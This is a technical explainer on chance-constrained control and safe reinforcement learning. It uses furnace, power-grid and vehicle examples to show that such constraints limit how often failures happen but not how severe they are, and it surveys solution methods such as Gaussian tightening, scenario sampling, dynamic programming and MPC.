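# Chance-constrained control and safe reinforcement learning: limits on how often failures happen, not on how bad they are

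## What a chance constraint limits and what it leaves free

A chance constraint requires that the probability of breaking some limit stay at or below a stated level. Planners and engineers use such constraints where random events make it impractical to rule out failure, for instance in power grids, water management and chemical plants. In chance-constrained control, a designer computes a controller from a model of the system and its disturbances. In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to earn a reward while meeting a safety requirement, which may be a chance constraint. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes the chance constraint as a compromise, since keeping within the limit under every possible disturbance could cost too much or be impossible.

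A chance constraint restricts how often a controller may exceed a limit, but not by how much. A controller that overshoots a temperature limit by 2 degrees in one run out of twenty meets the same constraint as one that overshoots by 40 degrees equally often.

### The constraint and two other ways to write it

In a system whose state changes in steps, the state xₖ, an action uₖ and a random disturbance wₖ at step k determine the next state, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ). A policy, also called a controller, is a rule that picks each action from the observations so far. Because the disturbances are random, the same policy can produce a different run each time. The objective used to rank policies is usually expected total reward or its negative, expected total cost.

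The safety limit is a value that some quantity should not exceed. The margin g is the signed distance past it: positive when the limit is broken, zero or negative when it holds. For a whole run, let g be the largest margin at any step, so that one bad moment is enough to make the run a violation. The excess is max(g, 0), the size of the violation. Frequency means the probability of a violation. Severity means how bad a violation is, and the excess is the obvious measure of it, though duration or damage matters more in some applications. The chance constraint is then

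P(g > 0) ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted probability. Since g covers the whole run, this is a joint chance constraint: the probability of any violation during the run is at most ε. Many papers state the required safety instead of the permitted failure. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, for example, require the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least α, which makes ε = 1 − α.

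The probability can also be written as an expected value. Let the indicator 1{g > 0} be 1 in a run that breaks the limit and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability that a run breaks the limit, so the constraint becomes E[1{g > 0}] ≤ ε. *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints* (Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad, 2007) uses this form because many algorithms can handle a limit on an expected value by drawing samples. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses it to give a limit on collision probability the same general form as other reinforcement-learning constraints. The indicator doesn't record the size of a violation, so a run that goes 2 degrees over the limit counts the same as one that goes 40 degrees over.

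The other equivalent form comes from finance. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile, the smallest level t for which P(g ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ε. The chance constraint is equivalent to VaR(g) ≤ 0. If VaR is at most zero, then the margin g is at most zero with probability at least 1 − ε, so violations have probability at most ε. Conversely, if violations have probability at most ε, then t = 0 satisfies the condition in the definition, so the smallest such t is at most zero. Geng and Xie (2019) give the same equivalence in their review, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*. VaR is the level at which the worst ε share of outcomes begins, while conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over that share. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes CVaR as a metric of "how bad is bad".

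### The origin in heating oil

In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) studied how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented the approach as a general way to find decision rules for planning under uncertainty.

*Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces chance constraints to modelling work for Standard Oil of New Jersey. A first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, and its solution guarded against a "clairvoyant malevolence" that weather does not have. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but some weather would create more demand than it could meet. This had happened several times, and ending the crisis had taken extraordinary measures outside the company's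 control. So the modellers wanted a mathematical form for a commitment that the company would keep in all but rare cases.

The constraint in that early work did not account for the size of a shortfall or the cost of the extraordinary measures. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a later critique in *Management Science*, compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, which models both the corrective step after a bad outcome and the cost of that step. It concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

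### Worse failures, same constraint value

If two margins g and g′ are positive on exactly the same outcomes, then P(g > 0) = P(g′ > 0), whatever the positive values are. So if a policy breaks the limit in the same runs as before, but by a thousand times as much, the probability of breaking the limit is unchanged. It is also unchanged if an engineer cuts every overshoot from 40 degrees to 2.

A lemma in the 1972 paper amounts to the same thing. Charnes and colleagues define a decision rule's rejection region as the set of random outcomes for which the rule breaks the constraint. A rule that meets the problem's other requirements is feasible if and only if the probability of its rejection region is small enough, regardless of how badly the rule breaks the constraint there.

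A designer sometimes wants to limit only how often failures happen. Andrieu and colleagues separate qualitative from quantitative failure. If any pressure above a threshold kills, the failure is qualitative, and only the likelihood of crossing the threshold matters. An electricity company's failure to meet demand is quantitative, because it matters what share of the demand goes unserved and for how long. They hold that probability constraints should be used only for qualitative failures, partly because these constraints are hard to handle mathematically and easier alternatives exist for quantitative failures. One family of alternatives, weighted chance constraints, replaces the 0/1 indicator of failure with a function that grows with the size of the violation.

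In practice, chance constraints are also applied to quantitative failures. *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2017) applies them to an electricity grid, including some limits on voltages and line currents. Operators might tolerate violations of these limits if their magnitude and duration are not too large, which makes them quantitative failures in Andrieu's sense. The paper notes that its chance constraints limit the probability of a violation "but do not describe what happens" when one occurs. It suggests reading ε as the probability that the operator will have to take further control actions, and adds that nothing guarantees such actions will be available.

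### A furnace with four policies

Suppose the operator of a furnace must choose among four policies and requires that at most 5% of runs exceed the furnace's temperature limit. Under each policy, the runs that do not exceed the limit stay 10 degrees below it. Each policy's reward is its average per run.

| Policy | Runs that break the limit | Excess in those runs | Reward | VaR of the margin at ε = 5% | Meets the constraint |
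| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 2 degrees | 10 | −10 degrees | yes |
| B | 5% | 40 degrees | 11 | −10 degrees | yes |
| C | 8% | 1 degree | 12 | +1 degree | no |
| D | 1% | 30 degrees | 10.5 | −10 degrees | yes |

The constraint excludes C, which has the highest reward and the mildest violations. Of the three remaining policies, B has the highest reward, so it is the solution, even though its violations are the most severe. B would still be the solution if it overshot by 400 degrees instead of 40 with the same reward.

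The VaR column shows how little the constraint distinguishes between the feasible policies. A, B and D all have a VaR of −10 degrees because at least 95% of their runs end there, and the size of the violations in their other runs doesn't affect it. C's VaR does depend on the size of its violations, because 8% of its runs exceed the limit and the 5% quantile falls among them. If C overshot by 50 degrees, its VaR would be 50, but C already fails the constraint because its VaR is positive.

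Choosing a smaller ε does not reliably make violations less severe. At ε = 1%, only D satisfies the constraint, with its 30-degree overshoots, and A is excluded although it never goes more than 2 degrees over. Loosening the constraint to 8% lets C back in, and C is selected, so the operator who permits more violations ends up with the mildest ones. This is not a general law, since other numbers would give another order.

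Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* call a confidence level of 0.999 (ε = 0.001) meaningless unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution. Yet the power-flow paper reports that Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, requires ε ≤ 0.001 when it procures reserves.

### Unbounded severity, profitable severity, observed severity

The furnace example cannot show that chance constraints make failures worse, because B earns more than A only by assumption. Three separate claims need different support: that the constraint leaves severity unbounded, that an optimiser may gain from more severe failures, and that severity may have risen in some experiment.

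A chance constraint sets no bound on how severe violations can be. This follows from its definition, so no experiment could overturn it, and it holds for every ε above zero and every system in which violations can vary in size. The physics of the system may still limit severity, as when a furnace has limited fuel, but that limit is independent of the constraint.

Whether more severe failures bring a higher reward depends on the objective and on what the system allows. In the furnace they do, because B earns 11 and A earns 10. If B earned 9, the optimiser would choose D instead. The result also depends on what the reward leaves out. If the operator subtracted the cost of a cracked furnace lining, B might well earn less than A.

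Schmid and colleagues give a small example of a related gain. A system makes a single move. One action has zero cost and always ends in an unsafe state; the other has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. The required safety is 25%, so ε = 75%. Always taking the second action would give 50% safety, but the unique optimum chooses each action with probability one half. This halves the expected cost and uses the full allowance of failures, lowering safety to exactly 25%. The gain comes from the first action's lower cost and doesn't depend on how severe the failures are, because the example has only one unsafe state and every failure is equally severe.

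Finding out whether severity rose requires computing or training policies, recording how far the violating runs exceed the limit, and comparing that excess with a suitable baseline. Neither a count of violations nor a lower operating cost can show it. In a simulation by Schmid and colleagues, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6, and under the standard policy it occasionally abandoned the delivery to save energy. This is good evidence that optimisers exploit permitted failures, but it doesn't measure how far past a limit they go.

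### The expected-cost constraint

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning uses a different condition. Each step of a run incurs a safety cost c, and the expected total over the run must stay within a budget d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

A budget on expected cost limits neither the frequency nor the severity of failures separately. If the cost of a furnace run is its overshoot in degrees and the budget is an average of 0.1 degrees per run, Policy A just meets the budget, since 5% of 2 degrees is 0.1. A policy that overshoots by 100 degrees in one run out of a thousand also just meets it, as does one that overshoots by 0.1 degrees every time. Andrieu and colleagues write that a limit on an expected value gives "no direct control" over how much probability lies beyond the threshold. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the budget does not guarantee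 that every run stays within d.

Chance constraints and expected-cost constraints overlap. If the cost is 1 for a run that breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, the expected-cost constraint with d = ε is the chance constraint. If the cost is 1 for every step spent over the limit, keeping the expected cost within ε still guarantees the chance constraint, because each violating run costs at least 1. But meeting the chance constraint doesn't guarantee staying within that budget. A policy that breaks the limit in 5% of runs, for 20 steps each time, meets the chance constraint at ε = 5% but has an expected cost of 1, twenty times the budget. Mestres and colleagues note that an expected-cost constraint with a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, though the two formulations are not equivalent. Readers of a paper that reports "constraint satisfied" therefore need to check which constraint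 it used and, if it was an expected-cost constraint, what counted as cost.

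## Stating the constraint and computing a controller

Before picking ε, a designer has to decide whether the frequency of failures is the right thing to limit, because a chance constraint doesn't limit how bad they are, whichever algorithm is used to solve it.

### All-or-nothing and graded failures

Andrieu and colleagues would reserve probability constraints for qualitative (all-or-nothing) failures, partly because of what a designer can choose. Technical facts fix the threshold, such as the pressure that kills a person. The designer can choose the acceptable probability of reaching that pressure, which is the number needed to state a chance constraint. A limit on CVaR does not include the threshold and caps an average instead. They consider this a weakness, and they see no meaning in averaging pressures that are all fatal. For quantitative (graded) failures, they recommend adding a penalty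 for the amount of failure to the cost function or constraining a quantity that measures it.

A one-variable example of theirs shows why probabilities are awkward to optimise. The task is to choose a number u as close to 1 as possible while keeping it below a random threshold with probability at least 0.7. The threshold is normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.1, so the answer is u = −2.052. A standard algorithm moves u in small steps that lower the cost plus a multiplier times the violation probability, and raises the multiplier as long as the constraint is violated. At u = 1, which is 30 standard deviations above the threshold's mean, a violation is practically certain. The slope of the violation probability there is only about 10⁻¹⁹⁵, so an algorithm that starts at u = 1 stays there while the multiplier grows almost without limit. A constraint on the average amount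 by which u exceeds the threshold would not have this problem, because that amount is about 3 at u = 1 and falls steadily as u falls.

Whether a crash is all-or-nothing or varies in severity depends on the vehicle. If any contact with a wall destroys a small drone, the probability of collision is the right thing to limit. But a car collision at 60 km/h involves 144 times the kinetic energy of one at 5 km/h, and a limit on the probability of contact treats the two alike. Measuring the size of the violation might not help either. If the planner measures it as the distance by which the car overlaps an obstacle, it doesn't account for speed, so severity would need a separate measure.

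An overloaded power line heats up more the higher the current and the longer it flows, so overheating is a graded failure. But if a protective relay disconnects the line at a second, higher current threshold, the disconnection is all-or-nothing, because the line is out of service whether the current exceeded that threshold by 1% or by 20%. The operator may need a chance constraint for the disconnection and a different kind of limit for the heating.

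A useful test in both cases is whether anyone would pay to make a violation smaller without preventing it. The drone's owner would pay nothing for a gentler collision that still destroys the drone. The car's passengers and the line's operator would pay for a smaller violation, so a chance constraint alone doesn't capture everything they care about, because it ignores the size of a violation.

### One step or the whole run

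If frequency is the right quantity, the next choice is the event whose frequency to limit. Write gₖ for the margin at step k. A per-step constraint, also called a stage-wise or individual one, requires P(gₖ > 0) ≤ ε separately at every step, whereas a joint constraint applies ε to the run as a whole. The two can differ enormously. Take runs of 100 steps and three policies:

- *Scattered*: each step breaks the limit with probability 1%, independently of the others.
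- *Bunched*: 1% of runs are over the limit from the first step to the last, and the rest never are.
- *Brief*: 2% of runs break the limit for a single step, which is equally likely to be any of the 100.

| Policy | Violation probability at each step | Runs with a violation | Steps over the limit in such a run | Per-step limit of 1% | Joint limit of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered | 1% | 63.4% | 1.6 on average | met | broken |
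| Bunched | 1% | 1% | 100 | met | met |
| Brief | 0.02% | 2% | 1 | met | broken |

The 63.4% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. A per-step limit cannot distinguish the scattered policy from the bunched one. It does restrict the expected number of violating steps, which is the sum of the per-step probabilities and equals 1 per run for both policies. It does not restrict how those steps are distributed across runs or how large the violations are.

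A joint chance constraint doesn't account for how long violations last or how far they go over the limit. At 1%, the bunched policy meets the constraint and the brief policy fails it, although the brief policy spends one fiftieth as much time over the limit on average.

In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) explain that per-step constraints are popular for tasks with no fixed end because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. For example, the scattered policy would complete 1,000 steps without a violation in 0.004% of runs. For tasks of finite length, they consider a guarantee on the whole trajectory more meaningful. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) similarly objects that constraints on single predicted time points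 do not guarantee the stated safety level for the trajectory the system actually follows. For tasks with no fixed end, computing a policy that satisfies a joint constraint without conservative approximations, meaning ones more cautious than ε requires, is still an open challenge, according to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026).

### Splitting the allowance over the steps

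The exact probability of a violation at some point in a run is hard to compute because it requires an integral over many correlated variables. Geng and Xie list this as one of the two main difficulties of chance-constrained optimisation. The other is that the set of feasible decisions is often non-convex, meaning that a blend of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable, so a solver can get stuck on a poor plan.

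Designers usually avoid computing the integral by using Boole's inequality (the union bound), under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. They give each step k a limit γₖ on the probability of failure at that step, with the limits adding up to at most ε. Any policy that stays within every limit satisfies the joint constraint.

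Dividing the allowed failure probability equally among the steps makes the controller more cautious than the constraint requires, by an amount that depends on how violations cluster. If at most ε = 1% of runs may contain a violation and each run has 100 steps, an equal split allows a 0.01% chance of violation at each step. If violations are independent, 0.995% of runs then contain at least one, which is almost the full 1%. If a run that violates the constraint at one step does so at every step, only 0.01% of runs contain a violation, a hundredth of what the constraint permits. Real violations tend to cluster, since a furnace that is too hot now will probably still be too hot a second later.

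The allowed probability of failure need not be split equally. A vehicle that has to pass one narrow gap does better to use most of it there. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) let the optimiser choose the split, because the best split can change as the system moves and a fixed one often gives conservative plans.

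### Tightening the limit under Gaussian noise

With a linear system, a linear limit and Gaussian noise, each per-step chance constraint turns into an ordinary inequality. The designer first predicts the mean margin mₖ that a plan of inputs would produce at step k. The next quantity is the margin's standard deviation σₖ, which depends on the noise accumulated by then and on how strongly the controller corrects for it. The violation probability is at most γₖ exactly when

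mₖ + Φ⁻¹(1 − γₖ) σₖ ≤ 0,

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. For a permitted probability of 5% the factor is 1.645, so the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed the limit. What remains is a deterministic problem: find the cheapest plan whose mean stays that far inside.

If a furnace's temperature has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the mean must stay 6.6 degrees below the limit to keep the chance of exceeding it to 5%, and 9.3 degrees below to keep it to 1%. If the 1% instead covers 100 steps together and is split equally among them, the mean must stay 3.72 standard deviations, or 14.9 degrees, below the limit.

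For a fixed γₖ no larger than 50%, this formulation is exact and efficient solvers exist. Geng and Xie suggest that this may be the only kind of chance constraint that is easy to solve. The problem becomes harder when the feedback, the rule by which later inputs correct for earlier disturbances, must also be optimised. Feedback changes σₖ and the risk split changes the factor multiplying it, so optimising both makes the problem non-convex. Many methods alternate between the two, optimising one while holding the other fixed, but this isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg instead compute a set of candidate feedback rules in advance, then optimise the choice among them together with the risk split. They replace the quantile function with an approximation that specialised solvers can handle.

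Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so an input correction proportional to it can be too. The designer therefore cannot impose a hard limit on the planned inputs and has to put a chance constraint on them instead, even though a real valve has a hard stop.

Some information about severity enters the constraint here through σ. When the constraint is just met at 5%, violations exceed the limit by 0.42σ on average, which is 1.7 degrees in the furnace. But the constraint does not limit σ itself. A plan with σ = 40 degrees and a mean 66 degrees below the limit also satisfies it, and its violations average 17 degrees. Minimising cost usually favours a small σ, because more noise requires a lower mean, which tends to cost money. This incentive disappears where a low mean is cheap.

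The 0.42σ also depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the true distribution has the same mean and 95% quantile but a longer tail, the plan still breaks the limit in 5% of cases, but the violations could be many times larger than the Gaussian model predicts. A designer who trusts only the mean and the variance can use the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for every distribution with that mean and variance but still bounds only the frequency of violations. At 5% it raises the factor from 1.645 to 4.36, which Marques Barbosa and Löfberg consider significantly conservative when the noise is Gaussian.

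### Sampling disturbances

The scenario method needs no formula for the noise. The designer collects N independent disturbance sequences, from records or a simulator, and finds the plan with the lowest objective value that stays within the limit for all of them. The designer can then calculate the probability that a new disturbance sequence from the same source will break the limit. This guarantee requires the margin to be a convex function of the decision variables.

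The main choice is N. With too few scenarios the plan may break the limit too often, and with very many it guards against almost everything and becomes needlessly expensive. Geng and Xie give the condition for a problem with n decision variables:

Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i scenarios out of N, and β is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample produces a plan that violates the limit more often than ε. With a single decision variable, the condition simplifies to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, so ε = 5% and β = one in a million require 270 scenarios. A looser rule of thumb for larger problems is N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n). With n = 10 variables and the same β, it gives 953 scenarios at ε = 5% and about 47,600 at ε = 0.1%, the level that Swissgrid requires for its reserves.

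The number of variables, n, matters because in a convex problem at most n scenarios determine the plan, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. When data are scarce, the designer can solve the problem with the available scenarios, count how many determined the solution, and use that count to calculate an upper bound on the plan's violation probability. If the bound is too high, the designer must collect more data.

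Unlike the Gaussian formula, this method responds directly to extreme disturbances if they are in the sample. One violent storm among the 953 scenarios can shape the whole plan, because the plan must stay within the limit during that storm too. But a storm that occurs once in 10,000 runs will be missing from about 91% of such samples. The guarantee covers only how often a new disturbance breaks the limit.

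A variant called sample average approximation lets the plan fail in a fixed share of the scenarios. In the usual formulation, which Geng and Xie describe, each scenario i gets a switch zᵢ that is 0 or 1, and the limit becomes g ≤ M·zᵢ. The ordinary limit applies when zᵢ is 0, but when zᵢ is 1 the excess can be anything up to M, a constant chosen to be too large to restrict the plan. The solver sets the switches along with the plan, and it improves the objective most by dropping the scenarios whose limits would worsen it most. These may well be the most extreme scenarios, so the variant can discard the information about extremes that the basic method used.

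### Dynamic programming with a binary state

Dynamic programming computes a policy backwards from the last step. It finds the lowest expected remaining cost for every possible state, then uses these values to choose the best actions one step earlier, and so on back to the start. A joint chance constraint disrupts this procedure because the best action now depends on whether the run has already broken the limit, which the current state doesn't record.

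Schmid and colleagues solved the problem in 2023 by adding one bit to the state. The bit b is 1 as long as the run has been safe. It drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there, so the expected value of b at the end is the probability of a safe run. The journal version, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), appeared under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*. The computation goes as follows:

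1. Find the cheapest policy with no constraint. If it is already safe enough, the work is done. Then find the safest possible policy. If even that one breaks the limit too often, the problem has no solution.
2. Choose a multiplier λ, the price of an unsafe run. Give every run that ends with b = 1 a reward of λ and solve by dynamic programming. In the last step the value of a state x with bit b is its final cost minus λb, and in each earlier step it is the lowest achievable sum of immediate cost and expected next value.
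3. Compute how often the resulting policy breaks the limit. A higher λ never makes the optimal policy less safe, so if the violation probability is above ε, raise λ, and otherwise lower it. Each trial halves the interval that contains the right value (bisection).
4. Stop when the interval is small enough, and mix the policies found at its two ends.

Mixing is necessary because the violation probability can jump as λ changes. Suppose ε is 5%, and the policies on either side of the right λ break the limit in 3% and 9% of runs. Before each run, the controller picks one of them at random, the safer with probability two thirds, and follows it to the end. This gives a violation probability of exactly 5%. Two policies are always enough. If each policy is a point on a chart of cost against violation probability, mixing two policies reaches the straight line between their points, and the best achievable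 trade-offs all lie on single points or on a line between two.

In a third of the runs in the example, the controller follows a policy that breaks the limit almost twice as often as permitted. The constraint holds only on average over the initial draw that selects the policy. The two policies may also differ in how bad their violations are, but the mixture is optimal for the stated problem whichever policy has the worse ones.

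The bit carried in the state is the 0/1 indicator from the chance constraint, so the constraint conveys no information about how severe a failure is. In a simulation of a vehicle that steers at constant speed, with ε = 10%, bisection gave λ = 12,645, while the average run cost 7,260. A run loses those 12,645 units once, whether it enters the forbidden area for one step or stays there to the end, and from then on the controller only minimises running cost. Schmid and colleagues say that their formulation is made for tasks that start afresh after each run, repeat indefinitely, and have constraints that become redundant once violated. This is close to the all-or-nothing failure of Andrieu and colleagues. To handle graded failures, the designer would have to replace the bit with a number, such as the largest violation so far, which would make the table of states much larger.

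This method is exact for the joint constraint, apart from errors due to the grid of states, so it can be used to measure how much performance is lost to the union bound. An earlier dynamic programme, which relies on Boole's inequality and adds a penalty λ for every unsafe step, provides the comparison. In a second simulation of the steered vehicle, the positions with the lowest cost lay inside the forbidden area. With ε = 40%, the earlier method found a policy with a cost of 5,822, while the method with the binary state found one with a cost of 4,122. With ε = 90%, the costs were 4,113 and 1,522. In a fishery model, the aim was to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above a critical level in at least 75% of runs. The earlier method had no solution for this problem because the union bound was too conservative.

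These permitted probabilities are far higher than most safety applications would accept, and they make the union bound look worse than it would at 1%. If complete safety is attainable, the bound's excess caution vanishes as ε approaches zero.

The union bound can also rank policies wrongly. In another example from the same paper, one policy has a 10% chance of leaving the safe area at the first of three steps and then staying out, while another has a 20% chance of leaving it only at the last step. Adding the probabilities of being outside at each step gives 30% for the first policy and 20% for the second, because the sum also depends on how long a policy stays outside. If their control costs are equal, the earlier method picks the second policy at every positive λ, although it fails twice as often. The second policy may be better for a designer who cares about time spent outside the safe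 area, but the stated constraint was on the frequency of unsafe runs.

*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bisection with two linear programmes. The first finds the right λ, and the second finds the policies to mix. The result is exact when there are finitely many states and actions. The paper also extends the method to tasks where the system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. For these tasks, the bit becomes a variable with three values: failed, still safe and arrived.

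All these versions need a value for every state, which limits them to small systems. The vehicle simulation used a grid of 50 by 50 positions and eight headings. A system with ten state variables at 50 levels each would need about 10¹⁷ values.

### Re-solving the problem at every step

Larger systems often use stochastic model predictive control (MPC). At each step the controller measures the state, computes a plan for a limited number of future steps subject to chance constraints, applies the plan's first input, and repeats. The plans can be computed using Gaussian tightening or sampled scenarios. Replanning lets the controller react to what has happened, but it also changes what ε means.

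When a controller replans, a run can fail more often than the guarantee for each plan allows. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) uses samples to calibrate a region, or tube, around the planned trajectory. The system stays within its state and input limits as long as the prediction errors stay inside the tube, and the method bounds the probability of any violation over one planning horizon. This theorem assumes that the controller carries out the whole plan, but MPC replans at each step, and each new plan is allowed the same probability of failure. If every plan may fail with probability 1% and puts all of that risk on its first step, a run of 100 steps fails with probability 63.4%, the same as for the scattered policy. The theorem also doesn't bound how far the system will exceed its limits when the errors leave the tube.

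A disturbance can also push the system so far out that no plan satisfies the constraint. If the noise is bounded, the designer can tighten the limits enough to rule this out. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, and sooner or later it will carry the state out of any bounded region. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, describe two common responses. One is to switch to a backup controller. The other is to ignore the measured state and plan from a fictitious one, such as the state predicted a step earlier, from which a feasible plan still exists. They object that the second response preserves a guarantee that no longer means anything, just as a low probability of a puncture, calculated before the journey, is no use to a driver who already has a flat tire and must fix it.

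Their own method plans from the measured state and, if necessary, stretches the limits by a factor γ ≥ 1. The cost function includes a penalty proportional to γ − 1 to keep the stretching small. They prove that the chance constraints hold for the stretched limits, and that the expected need for stretching vanishes over time.

The size of a violation matters here, since a state far outside the limits requires a larger γ, and so a larger penalty, than one just outside. But the penalty applies to recovering from an excursion and doesn't account for overshoots that future noise might cause, so it does little to discourage plans whose rare failures are large.

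An MPC scheme can also limit a quantity that depends on the size of a violation, instead of limiting its probability. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) covers linear systems whose constraints use general risk measures, including CVaR. It relies on indirect feedback, in which the measured state affects a plan's objective but not its constraints, a practice that Fiacchini and colleagues criticise.

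## Why an optimiser can make permitted failures worse

In the furnace example, policy B had both the worst failures and the highest reward, but only by assumption. Whether an optimiser would find such a policy in a real system depends on four premises:

1. The constraint depends on whether a violation occurs and not on its size.
2. The constraint binds: without it, the best policy would break the limit more often than ε allows.
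3. The objective improves when the policy gives up safety in some runs, or when violations get deeper.
4. The policy can influence which runs fail, or how badly.

Whether failures get worse also depends on what they are compared with. The average size of the violations can grow simply because the constraint has removed the mild ones. These four premises are not enough to establish the stronger claim that the worst runs end further past the limit than they would have without any constraint.

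By definition, chance constraints limit how often failures happen, not how severe they are, except for weighted chance constraints. If the constraint does not bind, its multiplier λ is zero. Failures may still be severe in that case, but the constraint did not make them so.

The premise about the objective covers two incentives. If giving up safety saves money, an optimiser will use all the permitted failures, raising their frequency to ε. That alone does not make any failure deeper. Failures get deeper only if a deeper violation is cheaper than a shallow one, or results, at no extra cost, from something cheaper.

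The premise about influence takes more work to test, because a policy can affect severity in at least three ways.

### A wider spread at the same frequency

Suppose the margin g has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the constraint binds at ε = 5%, so that m = −1.645σ. The average excess in the runs that break the limit is then

E[g | g > 0] = m + σ φ(1.645)/0.05 = (2.063 − 1.645)σ ≈ 0.42σ.

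Here φ is the standard normal density, and φ(1.645)/0.05 = 2.063 is the average of a standard normal variable over its top 5%.

If the policy can move the mean but not the spread, the constraint makes violations milder as well as rarer. When the mean is at the limit, half of all runs exceed it, by 0.80σ on average. Moving the mean back until only 5% of runs fail reduces the average excess to 0.42σ. The excess is 0.34σ at ε = 1% and 0.28σ at ε = 0.1%. So the argument fails for a system in which noise of a fixed size is added to whatever the controller does.

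The result changes if the policy can also affect the spread, σ. Doubling σ and moving the mean twice as far from the limit keeps the frequency of violations at 5% but doubles their size at every quantile. Once σ has grown by a factor of more than 1.9, the average violation is larger than under the policy whose mean sits on the limit.

An optimiser will only do this if the benefit of the wider spread exceeds the loss from the lower mean. Suppose a furnace operator can reduce wear on the fuel valve by adjusting it less often, but this raises the temperature's standard deviation from 4 to 8 degrees. To keep violations at 5%, the mean has to drop by another 6.6 degrees. If each degree reduces output by 1 unit per run, adjusting the valve less often is worthwhile when the reduction in wear is worth more than 6.6 units of output per run. At ε = 1% the mean would have to drop by 9.3 degrees, so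 a smaller ε makes this trade less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

### Failing where safety costs most

The multiplier shows which runs an optimiser will allow to fail. Solving the constrained problem amounts to minimising

E[cost] − λ P(run stays safe),

so each run pays its own cost and earns λ if it stays safe, while a run that breaks the limit earns nothing, however small the violation. If the controller can tell how much it would cost to keep a particular run safe, the best rule is to pay when that cost is below λ. Otherwise it is to take the cheapest action available, however large the violation.

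Suppose heat surges of different sizes hit a furnace running at its limit, and the controller observes each surge as it begins. Cooling costs 1 unit per degree, and the objective includes only this cost.

| Surge | Share of runs | Overshoot without a constraint | Overshoot at ε = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 80% | none | none |
| 5 degrees | 10% | 5 degrees | none |
| 20 degrees | 5% | 20 degrees | none |
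| 60 degrees | 5% | 60 degrees | 60 degrees |

With the constraint, the lowest-cost policy cools the 5-degree and 20-degree surges and leaves the 60-degree ones uncooled, at an average cost of 1.5 per run. Leaving the 20-degree surges uncooled instead would raise the average to 3.5. Any λ between 20 and 60 gives the lower-cost policy. The policy doesn't partly cool the 60-degree surges because cooling one by 30 degrees would add a cost of 30 and it would still count as a failure. If the operator tightens ε to 1%, the policy has to cool four fifths of the largest surges, but the remaining fifth still overshoot by 60 degrees.

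The constraint raises the average overshoot among violating runs from 22.5 degrees to 60 because it concentrates the failures in the worst runs. But no run is hotter than before, and the average overshoot over all runs falls from 4.5 degrees to 3.

This depends on the controller observing the surge. If it had to choose one level of cooling in advance for all runs, it would need 20 degrees to meet the constraint, and the largest surges would overshoot by 40 degrees instead of 60. That policy costs much more, at 20 units per run, but it can't choose which runs to let fail.

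It also depends on safety reducing performance most where failures are most severe. This is often the case, because larger disturbances usually take more effort to correct, but it doesn't have to be. If coolant were scarce on some days, the optimiser might gain most by allowing failures during small surges on those days. Schmid and colleagues describe the general pattern in their paper on the binary-state programme. When every safe input performs poorly on the control objective, the optimal policy may favour inputs likely to violate safety. They call such policies "controversial" for many applications.

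### After the first violation

Under a joint constraint, a run that has broken the limit can no longer earn λ, so the best policy after that minimises cost alone. In the binary-state programme, the values for states with b = 0 are exactly those of the unconstrained problem. Schmid and colleagues therefore save computation by working out the policy for b = 0 once and keeping it fixed while they search for λ. A stricter ε raises λ, but it does not change what the controller does after a violation.

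This can turn a short accidental violation into a long one. Suppose a run has 100 steps, staying over the limit saves 1 unit of cooling per step, and λ is 60. Crossing the limit deliberately is worthwhile only if more than 60 steps remain. But if a disturbance pushes the furnace over the limit at step 70, the penalty λ already applies. Returning to the safe range would use 1 more unit of cooling for each of the remaining 30 steps without reducing the penalty, so the furnace stays too hot until the end.

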